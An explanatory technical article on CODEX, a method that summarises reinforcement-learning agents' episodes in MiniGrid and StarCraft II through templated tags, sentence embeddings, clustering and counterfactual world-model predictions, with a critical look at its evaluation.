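# Summarising a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour with clustered latent states and counterfactual demonstrations

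## Agents, latent states and the problem of explaining behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a numerical reward. Such agents have matched or beaten strong human players at Go, Atari games and StarCraft II. But an agent's rule for choosing actions is normally encoded in a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's numbers why the agent chose a particular action. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to make agents' behaviour understandable to people.

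One approach in that field is to summarise the long record of what an agent did in a few sentences. CODEX (Counterfactual Demonstrations for Explanation), which is unrelated to OpenAI's coding system of the same name, takes this approach. Mathes, Inman and colleagues (2023) describe each step of an agent's play in words, group similar descriptions and keep a few from each group. They also group the internal states of the agent's network, and they propose to show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

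### An agent and its task

Door Key is a task from MiniGrid, a collection of small, easily configured grid worlds that researchers use to test agents. A wall divides a room in two. The agent controls a red triangle, which has to fetch a key, open a locked door in the wall and reach a green square on the other side. At each step the agent receives a *state*, a description of where the triangle is and which way it faces, where the key, door and goal are, and whether the door is open. It responds with an *action*, such as turning left, moving forward, picking up the key or opening the door. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, which in this kind of task is usually zero until the triangle reaches the green square. One run from start to finish is an *episode*.

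The standard formal version of this is the Markov decision process, which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R: S \times A \to \mathbb{R}$ and a transition function $p: S \times A \to Pr(S)$ that gives the probability of each next state. The agent's *policy*, $\pi$, is its rule from states to actions. A deterministic policy names one action for each state, $\pi(s) = a$, while a stochastic one assigns a probability $\pi(a|s)$ to every action. Training looks for a policy with a high expected *return*, the total reward from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

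$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. CODEX explains DreamerV2 agents, and the DreamerV2 documentation includes an example on a 6-by-6 Door Key grid. The copy in Ecosyste.ms' *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) sets $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward twenty steps away counts for about 0.82 times as much as the same reward now.

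Two more quantities follow from the return. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. A higher $Q$ for turning left than for moving forward is about as close as the formalism comes to a reason for turning left, but it doesn't explain what makes turning left better.

StarCraft II is a much larger game, a real-time strategy game that requires fast, small actions and long-range planning at the same time. A *minigame* isolates one part of it, with a simplified environment and a single objective. Mathes and colleagues trained agents on two minigames through PySC2, DeepMind's programming interface to the game. They don't name the minigames, but their descriptions mention marines (foot soldiers), beacons and shards, which would fit two that come with PySC2: MoveToBeacon,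 where a marine walks to a marked spot, and CollectMineralShards, where two marines gather scattered crystals.

### Why the record does not explain the policy

Reading the complete record of states and actions from an episode is not enough to explain the agent's behaviour, for a few reasons.

The obvious difficulty is the amount of data. A Door Key episode that Mathes and colleagues show in detail has just 24 steps, but the agent's network holds a vector of 2,048 numbers for each step, which makes 49,152 numbers for one trip across a tiny room. The record of visible positions and moves is far shorter, but in StarCraft II even that record quickly becomes unreadable. Mathes and colleagues point to AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, whose play people could understand only through extensive empirical study.

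A shorter record would still leave out the purpose of each move. A left turn at step 3 may make sense only because of a door that the triangle reaches much later. Mathes and colleagues argue that existing methods for explaining reinforcement learning handle this badly, because an agent's actions change what it observes next and its objectives span many steps. SHAP, which assigns each input feature a share of the output, is the settled standard for explaining classifiers (programs that sort an input into a category). Reinforcement learning has nothing so well established. A SHAP-style method can show that the pixels around the key influenced the decision at step 3, but it reveals little about where the turn was leading.

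I think the most serious limitation of any record of an agent's behaviour is that it covers only the states the agent encountered. Suppose one policy steers to the key wherever it lies, while another has learned a fixed sequence of turns and steps that happens to work in this particular layout. Both produce the same episode here, and their behaviour differs only when somebody moves the key, so even a careful reading of the episode cannot distinguish them. Summarising the episode makes it shorter but does not solve this problem, which is a large part of why a method that begins by summarising also uses counterfactuals.

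### Explaining one action, explaining the whole

A *local* explanation accounts for a single choice, such as why the triangle turned left at step 3. A *global* explanation describes the policy as a whole, including whether the agent always fetches the key before it approaches the door. A good explanation of either kind need not help with the other. For example, the left turn may have a good local explanation even if the agent's overall behaviour is incoherent.

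Explanations also differ in when they are introduced. Engineers can build an *intrinsically* interpretable policy, which people can read from the start. An example is a short decision tree that sends the agent to the key if it doesn't have it, and to the door if it has the key and the door is closed. Engineers can also train an opaque network for performance and produce a *post hoc* explanation afterwards. The decision tree is itself the policy, so reading it shows the rules the agent follows. A post hoc explanation can be produced without changing the trained agent, but because it is separate from the policy, it can be wrong about the policy even when it reads well.

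Researchers have not agreed on how to sort the methods beyond this. In a survey published in October 2026 that covers more than 250 papers up to 2024, Saulières finds no consensus among a dozen earlier surveys and sorts methods by what they explain and how they explain it. A method may explain the agent's policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a particular action in a given situation. Saulières finds four ways of explaining a policy. One is to use an interpretable policy; 54 works learn a readable policy directly, and 34 fit a readable imitation to an opaque one. Another is to summarise what the agent can do, for instance through a set of state-action sequences or critical states. A third is to rewrite the decision process itself in human-readable terms, and the fourth is to give the user visual tools for inspecting the policy.

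Mathes and colleagues call CODEX a global post hoc method. It is clearly post hoc, but "global" is harder to justify. Each summary covers one episode, and in Saulières's scheme that seems closer to explaining a sequence than to explaining a policy. Someone who read a hundred summaries might well form a view of the policy, but they would have to combine the summaries themselves, because the method has no step that merges them.

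### The world model

Many agents learn directly which actions lead to reward, without a *world model*, which is a learned network that predicts what comes next given the present situation and an action. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, 2021) reports that DreamerV2 was the first agent to reach human-level performance on the 55-game Atari benchmark by learning its behaviour inside a world model. Mathes and colleagues chose DreamerV2 for CODEX because its world model lets them visualise counterfactuals.

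The model has five parts that matter here. Write $x_t$ for the image at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $r_t$ for the reward, with a hat on anything the model predicts or reconstructs:

- recurrent state: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$
- encoder: $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$
- predictor: $\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$
- reward predictor: $\hat{r}_t \sim p(\hat{r}_t \mid h_t, z_t)$
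- decoder: $\hat{x}_t \sim p(\hat{x}_t \mid h_t, z_t)$

The recurrent state $h_t$ works as a running memory. The function $f$ computes it deterministically from the previous memory, the previous encoding and the action just taken. The encoder then uses the new image and the memory to produce $z_t$, a compact code for what the image adds. In DreamerV2, this code consists of 32 variables, and the model samples each one from a probability distribution over 32 possible values. Any meaning these values have comes from training.

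The model has both parts because purely random transitions struggle to hold information over many steps, according to the lecture slides in ÚFAL's *NPFL139, Lecture 13*. In Door Key, for example, the model should retain the fact that the triangle picked up the key eight steps ago, which a chain of eight random draws could not hold reliably. This memory matters more when the agent sees only part of the grid, as in the documentation's Door Key example.

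The predictor estimates the code $z_t$ from the memory alone, without the image, so the model can run on its own. Given a latent state and an action, $f$ produces the next memory, the predictor supplies a plausible code, and the reward predictor estimates the reward. These steps can be repeated with further actions, none of which has to be one the agent took. The decoder can turn any latent state along the way into an image for a person to inspect. Hafner tests the model by giving it five real frames of an Atari game and then only the actions for the next 45 steps, and compares the decoded predictions with the true video. The agent learns its policy from the compact states, and the images serve only for inspection.

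Training pushes the model to reconstruct each image, predict the reward, and bring the predictor's guess and the encoder's output together. Moving a good encoding towards a bad guess would also close the gap, so DreamerV2 moves the guess towards the encoding faster than the other way round. When Hafner blocked parts of the training signal, learning from the images proved crucial, while the states supported accurate reward predictions even when reward information had not shaped them. This matters for explaining behaviour from latent states, because they primarily encode what is needed to reconstruct the image. A sharp change in the latent state when a door opens could mean that the agent's situation has changed in a way that affects its choices, or only that the image has changed.

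The policy comes from two further networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates the return. Both learn from trajectories that the world model generates. Over 200 million steps of real play, DreamerV2 predicts 468 billion latent states, or roughly 2,300 for every real step, so the actor's behaviour depends heavily on the model's predictions, including their errors. This is a decent reason to consult the model when explaining the agent. But once training is over, the actor goes straight from the latent state to an action without running the model forward. A predicted future can therefore show what the model associates with an action, but it doesn't record how the agent chose that action.

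For each step, CODEX takes one vector of 2,048 numbers from this machinery. Mathes and colleagues call this vector a Dreamer state and describe it as "discrete+continuous", but they do not say how many numbers are of each kind. (They write $z$ for the whole vector, while the equations above use $z$ only for the code.) If they kept Hafner's sizes, the code would have 32 variables with 32 values each, taking up 1,024 places, each a zero or a one. That would leave 1,024 continuous numbers for the recurrent state, so half of what they cluster would be the code for the current step and half would be memory.

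DreamerV3, the 2023 successor, kept the recurrent design and added normalisation and rescaling techniques that let a single configuration handle more than 150 tasks, including collecting diamonds in Minecraft. Dreamer 4 (2025) replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and learned to collect diamonds entirely from recorded play.

### What clustering does

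Clustering groups items that lie close together by some measure of distance, and it needs no labelled examples. CODEX uses a kind of clustering algorithm that finds places where items crowd together. Given the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 30, such an algorithm would put 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 10, 11 and 12 in another, and leave 30 outside both as a *noise point*.

The groups depend a good deal on the user's settings. If a group must have at least four members, both groups in the example disappear. If two members are enough, another number near 30 would have formed a group with the stray. The measure of distance matters just as much. There is no obvious measure for sentences or network states, so the result depends heavily on how they are converted into numbers. The algorithm also doesn't name the groups it finds. It puts 1, 2 and 3 together, but a person or another procedure has to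 work out what they have in common.

The same idea works for vectors of 2,048 numbers, using distance in a high-dimensional space instead of the gap between two integers. CODEX uses it to form *semantic clusters*, which are groups of sentences about the episode, and *latent clusters*, which are groups of steps whose latent states lie close together. The sentences come from the positions and events in the game, whereas the latent states come from inside the agent, so even a perfectly clean semantic cluster may contain no information about how the agent decides.

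### CODEX in outline

The method came from research for the US Air Force. Timothy Mathes and Andrés Colón worked at Assured Information Security, a contractor; Jessica Inman at the Georgia Tech Research Institute; and Simon Khan at the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to its award abstract, reproduced by Inknowvation, the project aimed to show a user both what an agent expects to follow from its decision and what it expects would have followed from a different one. According to Assured Information Security's *CODEX* (2023), the team presented the paper on 31 August 2023 at a virtual workshop on explainable AI, part of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The procedure starts from recorded episodes of a trained DreamerV2 agent. Templates turn the positions and events at each step into short sentences, or *tags*. A language model converts each tag into a vector,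 and a clustering algorithm groups the vectors. A further procedure then picks a few tags from each group and puts them in time order as the summary. Separately, the same kind of clustering runs on the latent states to look for turning points in the episode. The team did all of this in both environments, though the latent states formed clusters only in MiniGrid. The remaining step, which gave the method its name, is to summarise what the world model predicts for the chosen action and for alternatives, and show both to a user. The paper's conclusion mentions summaries that represent factuals and counterfactuals, but its discussion describes the presentation of such summaries as ongoing research, and the paper reports no experiment with them.

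## Turning a gridworld episode into a short text summary

CODEX produces a text summary by writing tags, grouping them and choosing which to keep. Grouping is the most elaborate of these three stages, but the sentence templates that people wrote already determine much of the summary.

### Writing the tags

A template is a sentence with gaps for a program to fill. For MiniGrid, Mathes and colleagues wrote templates for the positions of the player (the red triangle), the goal, the key and the door. Others give the direction the player faces, whether the door is open, and whether the player has picked up the key. The rest describe reaching the goal and actions such as turning, moving forward or opening the door.

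CODEX writes state tags, such as "The door is closed", at every step while they remain true. Event tags, such as "The player picks up the key", appear only at the step where the event happens. Some events also create a lasting state. After the player takes the key, "The key has been picked up" seems to replace the key's position for the rest of the episode. Mathes and colleagues don't state this explicitly, but it fits the tag's wording and the clusters they found.

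CODEX takes its facts from images that DreamerV2's decoder produces. MiniGrid normally supplies the player's direction along with the image, but a decoded image comes without a list of positions and directions, so CODEX has to work out the direction from pixels. The team probably chose decoded images so that they could also summarise counterfactuals, because an imagined step exists only as a latent state and a tagging program could read it only once it was decoded.

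The decoder sometimes produces an image that could not occur in the game. CODEX has two extra templates for such images: "The player is facing a non-cardinal direction" and "The state of the door is unknown". This is better than assigning one of the four directions to a smeared triangle, but the templates only cover images that are visibly impossible. If the decoder draws a sharp key in the wrong square, CODEX will write an ordinary tag with the wrong coordinates.

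### Reading the direction from pixels

To find the player's direction, CODEX uses *image moments*, which are weighted sums over the pixels of an image. If $I(x,y)$ is the brightness of the pixel at $(x,y)$, the moments are

$$M_{pq} = \sum_x \sum_y x^p y^q I(x,y)$$

$M_{00}$ is the total brightness, and the centre of the shape lies at $\bar{x} = M_{10}/M_{00}$ and $\bar{y} = M_{01}/M_{00}$. Three further numbers measure how the shape spreads around its centre:

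- horizontal spread: $\mu'_{20} = M_{20}/M_{00} - \bar{x}^2$
- vertical spread: $\mu'_{02} = M_{02}/M_{00} - \bar{y}^2$
- diagonal tilt: $\mu'_{11} = M_{11}/M_{00} - \bar{x}\bar{y}$

The angle of the shape's long axis is then

$$\Theta = \frac{1}{2}\arctan\left(\frac{2\mu'_{11}}{\mu'_{20} - \mu'_{02}}\right)$$

Take a crude triangle of eight pixels, each with brightness 1, pointing right:

```
       x=1  x=2  x=3  x=4
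y=1     #    #    .    .
y=2     #    #    #    #
y=3     #    #    .    .
```

Its centre is at (2, 2). The squares of the $x$ coordinates add up to 40, so the horizontal spread is 40/8 − 4 = 1. The squares of the $y$ coordinates add up to 36, so the vertical spread is 36/8 − 4 = 0.5. The products $xy$ add up to 32, so the tilt is 32/8 − 4 = 0. The angle is therefore ½ arctan(0/0.5) = 0, and the long axis is horizontal.

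If the triangle points up, the two spreads swap values. The fraction becomes 0/(−0.5), which is still zero, so the printed formula gives vertical and horizontal triangles the same angle. A program has to check which spread is larger or use the two-argument arctangent, which keeps track of the signs and gives 90 degrees here. The two-argument arctangent is common in image processing, and the CODEX code presumably uses this or a similar method.

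The angle alone can't tell left from right, because a triangle pointing left has the same spreads, and so the same angle, as its mirror image. *Revisiting Complex Moments For 2D Shape Representation and Image Normalization* (2010) describes the general problem that the principal axis of an elongated shape leaves two possible orientations. Mathes and colleagues claim only that their formula separates up or down from left or right, and they don't explain how CODEX then picks one of the pair. One workable method is to cube each pixel's signed horizontal distance from the centre and add up the results. The total is 6 for the triangle above and −6 for its mirror image, because the pointed end reaches further from the centre than the blunt end. But this is a third-order moment, and the CODEX paper mentions only first- and second-order ones.

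The formula also needs a triangle with a long axis. An equilateral triangle spreads equally in all directions, so the numerator and denominator are both zero and the angle is undefined.

### What people would write instead

Template tags don't include reasons for the agent's actions. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Human language explanation for a decision making agent via automated rationale generation*, instead trained models to explain single actions and sequences of actions in free text, and tested them in Pong and MiniGrid. Mathes and colleagues call this work closely related to their own, but object that it requires a large set of human annotations and describes why a person would expect the agent to act.

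The objection applies to rationale generation in general. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) defines the task as explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it, and accepts that the text does not literally expose the agent's inner workings. Someone watching the left turn at step 3 in Door Key might write "I'm turning towards the key", which is more helpful than "The player turns left" if it's true. But the same person would probably write the same sentence about an agent that had only memorised a sequence of moves. Nguyen and colleagues report that their generated rationales correlate highly with experts' rationales, which is good evidence that the text resembles what an expert would write, but much weaker evidence about why the agent acted as it did.

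Templates make it unnecessary to guess at the agent's motives, but someone still has to decide in advance which objects matter and write sentences for them, and do it again for each new game. If a Door Key agent had learned to steer by the gap between two walls, no tag would mention the gap. CODEX needs no annotators largely because a dozen or so templates cover nearly everything that can happen in MiniGrid.

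### Grouping the sentences

CODEX next converts every tag into an embedding. Mathes and colleagues compared three existing language models for this, without training them further. BERT-base is a general-purpose English model. The team tried BERTweet because tags are short and its training data includes short texts. The version of MiniLM they used had extra training in recognising paraphrases, which they thought might help with tags that differ by only a word. BERT-base and BERTweet turn each tag into 768 numbers, and MiniLM turns it into 384.

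UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) then reduces each vector to two numbers, so that every tag becomes a point on a plane. It finds each vector's nearest neighbours and links them in a network, with stronger links for closer neighbours. It then adjusts the points' positions on the plane over many rounds, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. CODEX runs 500 rounds and sets no minimum distance between points. The resulting plot usually shows fairly well which items are neighbours, but the distance between two far-apart groups means little.

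The setting *n_neighbors* determines how many neighbours UMAP considers for each point. A low value preserves small local groups, possibly as separate islands. A higher value links points across wider distances, which preserves more of the overall arrangement but can blur the small groups.

HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm, then finds the clusters on the plane. In the earlier example of 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 30, joining neighbours that are no more than 20 apart links all seven numbers into one chain. When the permitted gap falls below 18, 30 separates from the rest, and when it falls below 7, the remaining numbers split into the groups 1, 2, 3 and 10, 11, 12. HDBSCAN follows these splits, keeps the pieces that are large enough to count as clusters, and treats the points in smaller pieces as noise.

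The *min_cluster_size* setting sets the minimum number of points a group needs to count as a cluster. CODEX uses a variant that keeps the clusters that do not split any further and ignores the larger ones that contained them.

### Choosing the tags to keep

For each cluster, CODEX uses Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA) to pick an *exemplar*, a single tag that represents the rest. LDA is a statistical model that people normally use to find topics in collections of documents. It treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. A topic in a newspaper archive might give high probabilities to "goal", "match" and "referee".

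CODEX has LDA treat phrases as words, allowing any phrase length from that of the shortest tag in the cluster to that of the longest. If all the tags are the same length, every phrase is a complete tag, and the most probable one can go straight into the summary. If the lengths differ, LDA can pick a fragment. For example, if a cluster contains "The player turns left" (four words) and "The player reached the goal" (five words), the four-word phrases include the incomplete "The player reached the". When LDA returns a fragment, CODEX finds the tags that contain it and keeps the one closest to the cluster's *centroid*, the average of its vectors.

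One exemplar may misrepresent a mixed cluster, so CODEX also compares the exemplar's vector with the vector of every other tag in the cluster. It uses *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and adds any tag with a similarity below 0.6 to the summary. Mathes and colleagues took this threshold from earlier work on semantic similarity and did not test other values on MiniGrid. They write that the added tags "presumably" make the summary more informative. That is plausible, but the rule compares each tag only with the exemplar, so two nearly identical outliers could both be added.

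Finally, CODEX sorts the chosen tags by step number. MiniGrid tags contain no step numbers (the StarCraft II tags do), so the order of events in a MiniGrid summary comes entirely from this sorting. "The key has been picked up" may occur at nineteen steps, and all the copies have the same embedding, so the selection rule doesn't ensure that the earliest is chosen. If the program attached a late copy's step number to the tag, the player would appear to get the key after opening the door. Mathes and colleagues don't mention how they handle this, but always taking the first copy would solve it.

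### Why CODEX writes no new sentences

The summary is *extractive*, meaning that every line is a tag CODEX had already generated, whereas an *abstractive* summary contains new sentences. Mathes and colleagues chose extraction because abstractive summarisers sometimes state things that their source does not support. They believe this choice helps users trust the summary, but they did not ask any users. Anyone who doubts a line can check it against the step it describes.

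*From Actions to Words* (Admoni and four colleagues, 2025) uses abstraction to summarise an agent's behaviour. Its method, SySLLM, starts much like CODEX, with fixed rules that turn each MiniGrid observation and action into words. It stores these captions, along with the reward so far, for a number of episodes, then prompts a large language model to summarise the whole collection instead of clustering the captions. The team demonstrated SySLLM on seven agents in five MiniGrid environments.

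This lets a language model describe habits that no single tag could express, such as an agent always checking the left side first. It also covers several episodes at once, which CODEX doesn't. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) reports that users strongly preferred the written summaries to demonstrations of the agent's behaviour. She also acknowledges that the more abstract and fluent an explanation becomes, the harder it is to check whether it reflects what the agent does. For example, a reader can't tell from any single step whether "The agent prefers the left side" is a fair summary of fifty episodes or an overgeneralisation from three.

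Extraction is safer in this respect, but the selection of lines can still mislead even when every line is true. Suppose the player picks up the key, wanders for thirty steps and then opens the door. The extra steps mostly add copies of tags that CODEX already had, and these fall into the same clusters, so the summary could look almost the same as that of an efficient run.

### Two scores for the clusters

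Mathes and colleagues had nothing to compare their summaries with, because no public collection of correct summaries existed for game-playing agents. They instead scored the clusters with two measures that need no correct answers.

The *silhouette coefficient* measures how well separated the clusters are. For one item, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

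$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

In the clusters {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12}, the number 2 has an average distance $a$ of 1 to the other members of its cluster and an average distance $b$ of 9 to the members of the other cluster, so its score is (9 − 1)/9, or about 0.89. For the number 3, $a$ is 1.5 and $b$ is 8, which gives 0.81. The average over all six numbers is 0.85. A perfect score of 1 requires $a$ to be zero, meaning that all members of a cluster lie in the same place.

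*Global cosine similarity* measures how alike the members of each cluster are. For each cluster, it takes the average cosine similarity between the vectors and the centroid, and then averages these results over all the clusters:

$$G = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_m}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of clusters and $g_k$ is the average for cluster $k$. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose one cluster contains the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their centroid is (0.8, 0.4), and each has a similarity of 0.894 to it. If a second cluster holds three copies of one sentence, its average is 1, and the global score is 0.947. The global score gives every cluster equal weight, regardless of size.

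### Results on 100 episodes

Mathes and colleagues ran the comparison on 100 MiniGrid episodes with 15,392 tags in total. For each language model, they tried all 25 combinations of five n_neighbors values (10 to 30) and five min_cluster_size values (5 to 25). All three models did best when both settings were 10. The last column below is the average of the two scores. The team measured the times on a graphics card with only 4 GB of memory to see whether CODEX could run on small devices.

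| Model | Parameters | Seconds per episode | Tags clustered | Silhouette | Cosine similarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 million | 3.19 | 98.8% | 0.916 | 0.986 | 0.951 |
| BERTweet | 135 million | 0.337 | 98.4% | 0.913 | 0.993 | 0.953 |
| MiniLM | 23 million | 0.059 | 98.6% | 0.902 | 0.964 | 0.933 |

The team chose MiniLM, which scored a little lower but was much smaller and faster. Speed hardly matters to someone who reads the summaries afterwards, because even BERT-base would process all 100 episodes in under five and a half minutes. It would matter more on a device that has to produce summaries in real time.

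BERT-base took more than nine times as long as BERTweet. Model size can't explain the difference, because BERTweet has more parameters and produces vectors of the same length. The 3.19 seconds reported for BERT-base may include a start-up cost, or the program may have padded short tags to a much greater length or processed them in smaller batches. Mathes and colleagues don't explain the difference, so their figure is a poor guide to how fast BERT-base can run.

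The choice of settings mattered far more than the choice of model. These are MiniLM's results with n_neighbors at 10:

| min_cluster_size | Tags clustered | Silhouette | Cosine similarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.1% | 0.719 | 0.983 | 0.851 |
| 10 | 98.6% | 0.902 | 0.964 | 0.933 |
| 15 | 93.8% | 0.863 | 0.928 | 0.895 |
| 20 | 89.4% | 0.793 | 0.887 | 0.840 |
| 25 | 84.6% | 0.696 | 0.832 | 0.764 |

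A smaller minimum cluster size leaves more tags outside the clusters, probably because HDBSCAN keeps the smallest clusters it can. With a minimum of five points, it can split a group of twenty similar tags into several clusters and discard the points between them. These clusters lie side by side, which lowers the silhouette score, but each is very uniform, so the cosine similarity stays high.

Episode length limits how large the clusters can be before they mix different sentences. The average episode has 154 tags, or around 26 steps if there are about six tags per step. A cluster of 25 identical sentences would therefore need a state that holds for practically the whole episode. Most clusters of that size have to mix different sentences, and both scores fall.

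The cosine scores may not be a fair way to compare the models. With the settings in the bottom row of the table, BERTweet still scores 0.950, against MiniLM's 0.832. BERTweet's clusters were presumably mixed as well, so it probably gives all of these sentences rather similar vectors. That would raise its cosine similarity whether or not its clusters were any better, so its narrow win over MiniLM may mean nothing. It would also make the 0.6 rule almost useless with BERTweet, since hardly any tag would differ enough from its exemplar. MiniLM seems a better choice for CODEX than the scores alone suggest.

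### Episode 8

Mathes and colleagues use episode 8 as their typical MiniGrid example. It has 24 steps and 145 tags. With MiniLM and both settings at 10, HDBSCAN placed every tag in one of nine clusters. The silhouette score was 0.966 and the cosine similarity was 0.979.

The summary has 11 lines. Nine clusters supply nine exemplars, so the 0.6 rule must have added the other two. Three of the lines cover what most people would consider the plot:

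- "The key has been picked up."
- "The door is open."
- "The player reached the goal."

Mathes and colleagues give the compression rate as 7.6 per cent, based on 11 summary lines for 145 tags. This slightly overstates the compression, because many of the tags are repetitions. The episode has only 24 steps, so the summary is nearly half as long as a list with one line per step.

Some of the remaining lines probably add little, because every cluster contributes an exemplar whether or not anything important happened in it. For instance, if the player's positions form a cluster, one position represents the whole route, and the reader learns only that the player was once on that square.

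The line about reaching the goal got into the summary differently from the other two. The player reaches the goal once, and a tag that occurs once can't form a cluster of ten, or even the smallest allowed cluster, which has two members. In episode 8 the tag was grouped with other tags, and the 0.6 rule kept it because it was sufficiently unlike the exemplar.

Picking up the key and opening the door are also single events, but they appear in the summary because CODEX repeats state tags for them afterwards. The door opens at step 14 of 24, so "The door is open" should occur only ten or eleven times, depending on whether the count starts at zero or one. This just meets the minimum cluster size of ten. If the player had reached the goal two steps sooner after opening the door, the tag could not have had its own cluster, and whether it appeared in the summary would have depended on the 0.6 rule.

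An event that leaves no lasting state has no such protection. It may become a noise point, which CODEX drops, or join a cluster whose exemplar resembles it too closely for the 0.6 rule to apply. For example, "The player drops the key" is worded much like "The player picks up the key", but an engineer would want to know if the player dropped the key in front of a locked door. The key's position would reappear as a state tag, though perhaps for too few steps to form a cluster. These risks follow from how the algorithms work; Mathes and colleagues did not test how often CODEX loses rare events in MiniGrid.

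### Repetition and the high scores

Most of the tags in an episode are exact copies of other tags, which makes them very easy to cluster. Scores above 0.9 are therefore less impressive than they sound, although Mathes and colleagues cite the dense, well-separated clusters as a benefit of their method.

At least 100 of the 145 tags in episode 8 must be repeats, assuming that the key, door and goal each have one position. Even if the player stood on a different square at each of the 24 steps, the templates could produce only about 44 different sentences. A language model gives identical sentences identical vectors, so their cosine similarity is 1 before any clustering.

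UMAP makes the repeated sentences stand out more. Suppose a sentence appears at all 24 steps and n_neighbors is 10. Each copy has 23 others at a distance of zero, so its nearest neighbours are all copies. UMAP therefore links the copies only to one another and places them in a tight, isolated group, which HDBSCAN can easily identify. Mathes and colleagues don't state whether they calculated the silhouette score on the two-dimensional points, but their discussion of the scores suggests they did. If so, UMAP's packing also raised that score.

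"The door is closed" and "The door is open" differ by one word, yet their clusters lie far apart in the picture of episode 8. Mathes and colleagues suggest that MiniLM can separate them because it was trained on paraphrases. A simpler explanation is that each sentence has about ten copies, so any model that gives the two sentences different vectors might produce separate clusters. BERT-base has no such training and had a slightly higher average silhouette than MiniLM, which counts against the team's explanation, though nobody has reported a comparison for this pair.

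High scores are therefore weak evidence of how well CODEX summarises an agent. An untrained agent that wandered around the room for 24 steps would also produce dozens of copies of "The door is closed" and "The goal is at (4, 4)", so its clusters would probably score very well too.

Grouping the tags by template would be a useful comparison. CODEX generates each sentence from a template, so the source of each one is already known. A short program could put all the player's positions in one group, all the copies of "The door is open" in another, and so on, without a language model, UMAP or HDBSCAN. There are eight kinds of ordinary state tag (four positions, the player's direction, the door open, the door closed and the key picked up), and HDBSCAN found nine clusters in episode 8. The match can't be exact, because the key's position appears at too few steps to form a cluster of ten. Still,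 the clustering seems to have mostly recovered the templates.

Mathes and colleagues could have scored these groups with the same two measures. They could also have compared the summaries with an even simpler one that lists each change in the door or the key at the step where it happens, and the moment the player reaches the goal. For episode 8, that would give the three important lines above in the right order, and it would never omit an event for being rare. If CODEX could not improve on it, the language model and the clustering would have added nothing in MiniGrid. They would be more useful if people or an image-captioning model wrote the tags, because the same event would then be worded in many ways and a program could no longer sort the sentences by template.

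## Summarising play in StarCraft II

StarCraft II has several moving units and many more objects than Door Key, where one triangle moves among a few objects. Most tags repeat in Door Key but hardly ever do in StarCraft II. Mathes and colleagues kept the same pipeline of MiniLM, UMAP, HDBSCAN and exemplar selection, so the main change is in the input sentences.

### Tags for marines, shards and groups

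| What happens | Template |
|---|---|
| A unit changes position | Marine/Beacon [ID] moves from (x, y) to (x, y) |
| An object appears | Beacon/Shard appears at (x, y) |
| A shard disappears | Shard [ID] is collected |
| A marine takes a shard | Marine [ID] collects shard [ID] |
| A distance changes | Marine [ID] moves closer to/farther from group/shard [ID] |
| One unit changes group | Entity [ID] leaves/joins group [ID] |
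| Several units change group | Entities [IDs] leave/join/form group [ID] |
| A group moves, merges or ends | Group [ID] moves from (x, y) to (x, y), merges with group [ID] or is dissolved |

These tags all describe events, which can last for several steps, so each tag begins with the event's first and last step, as in "5 -- 8 Marine 4299161601 moves farther from shard 4299423745". CODEX embeds these step numbers with the rest of the sentence, whereas in MiniGrid it used step numbers only to sort the finished summary.

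The ID numbers in the published summaries follow a pattern, although Mathes and colleagues describe them as randomly generated. The two marines' numbers differ by 262,144, and each shard's number is higher than theirs by a multiple of 262,144. They look like serial numbers assigned by the game. At that spacing, the range from the lowest shard number to the highest fits exactly 20 shards, the number CollectMineralShards starts with, so the example below probably comes from that minigame.

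Two marines and 20 shards give 40 marine-to-shard distances to track. One step by one marine can change 20 of them, and each change of direction can start a new batch of tags. This is probably why StarCraft II episodes have around three times as many tags as MiniGrid episodes.

### Episode 4

The team picked 100 of 5,000 StarCraft II episodes at random and inspected the clusters and summaries by eye. Because there were more tags, they raised min_cluster_size from 10 to 20 and the similarity threshold from 0.6 to 0.7, which lets more unusual tags into the summary.

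Their typical example, episode 4, has 530 tags. HDBSCAN placed 93.58 per cent of them in 12 clusters and left the other 34 as noise. The silhouette score was 0.605, compared with 0.966 for the MiniGrid example. Mathes and colleagues suggest that the long digit sequences in the IDs may have made the vectors more similar. The lack of repetition may matter at least as much, since the step numbers make nearly every StarCraft II sentence unique.

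CODEX kept 15 tags, or 2.8 per cent. Eleven record a marine moving closer to or farther from a shard, one records a shard appearing, and three record shards being collected. None of the 12 exemplars records a collection. The similarity rule added all three collection tags because they differed enough from their cluster's exemplar, "Shard 4304404481 appears at (81, 168)".

Collecting shards is the goal of the minigame, so this is an unreliable way to include it. Other collections may have scored slightly above 0.7 and been left out, so a reader can't use the summary to count the shards. The three lines also omit which marine collected each shard, although one of the templates would have included it.

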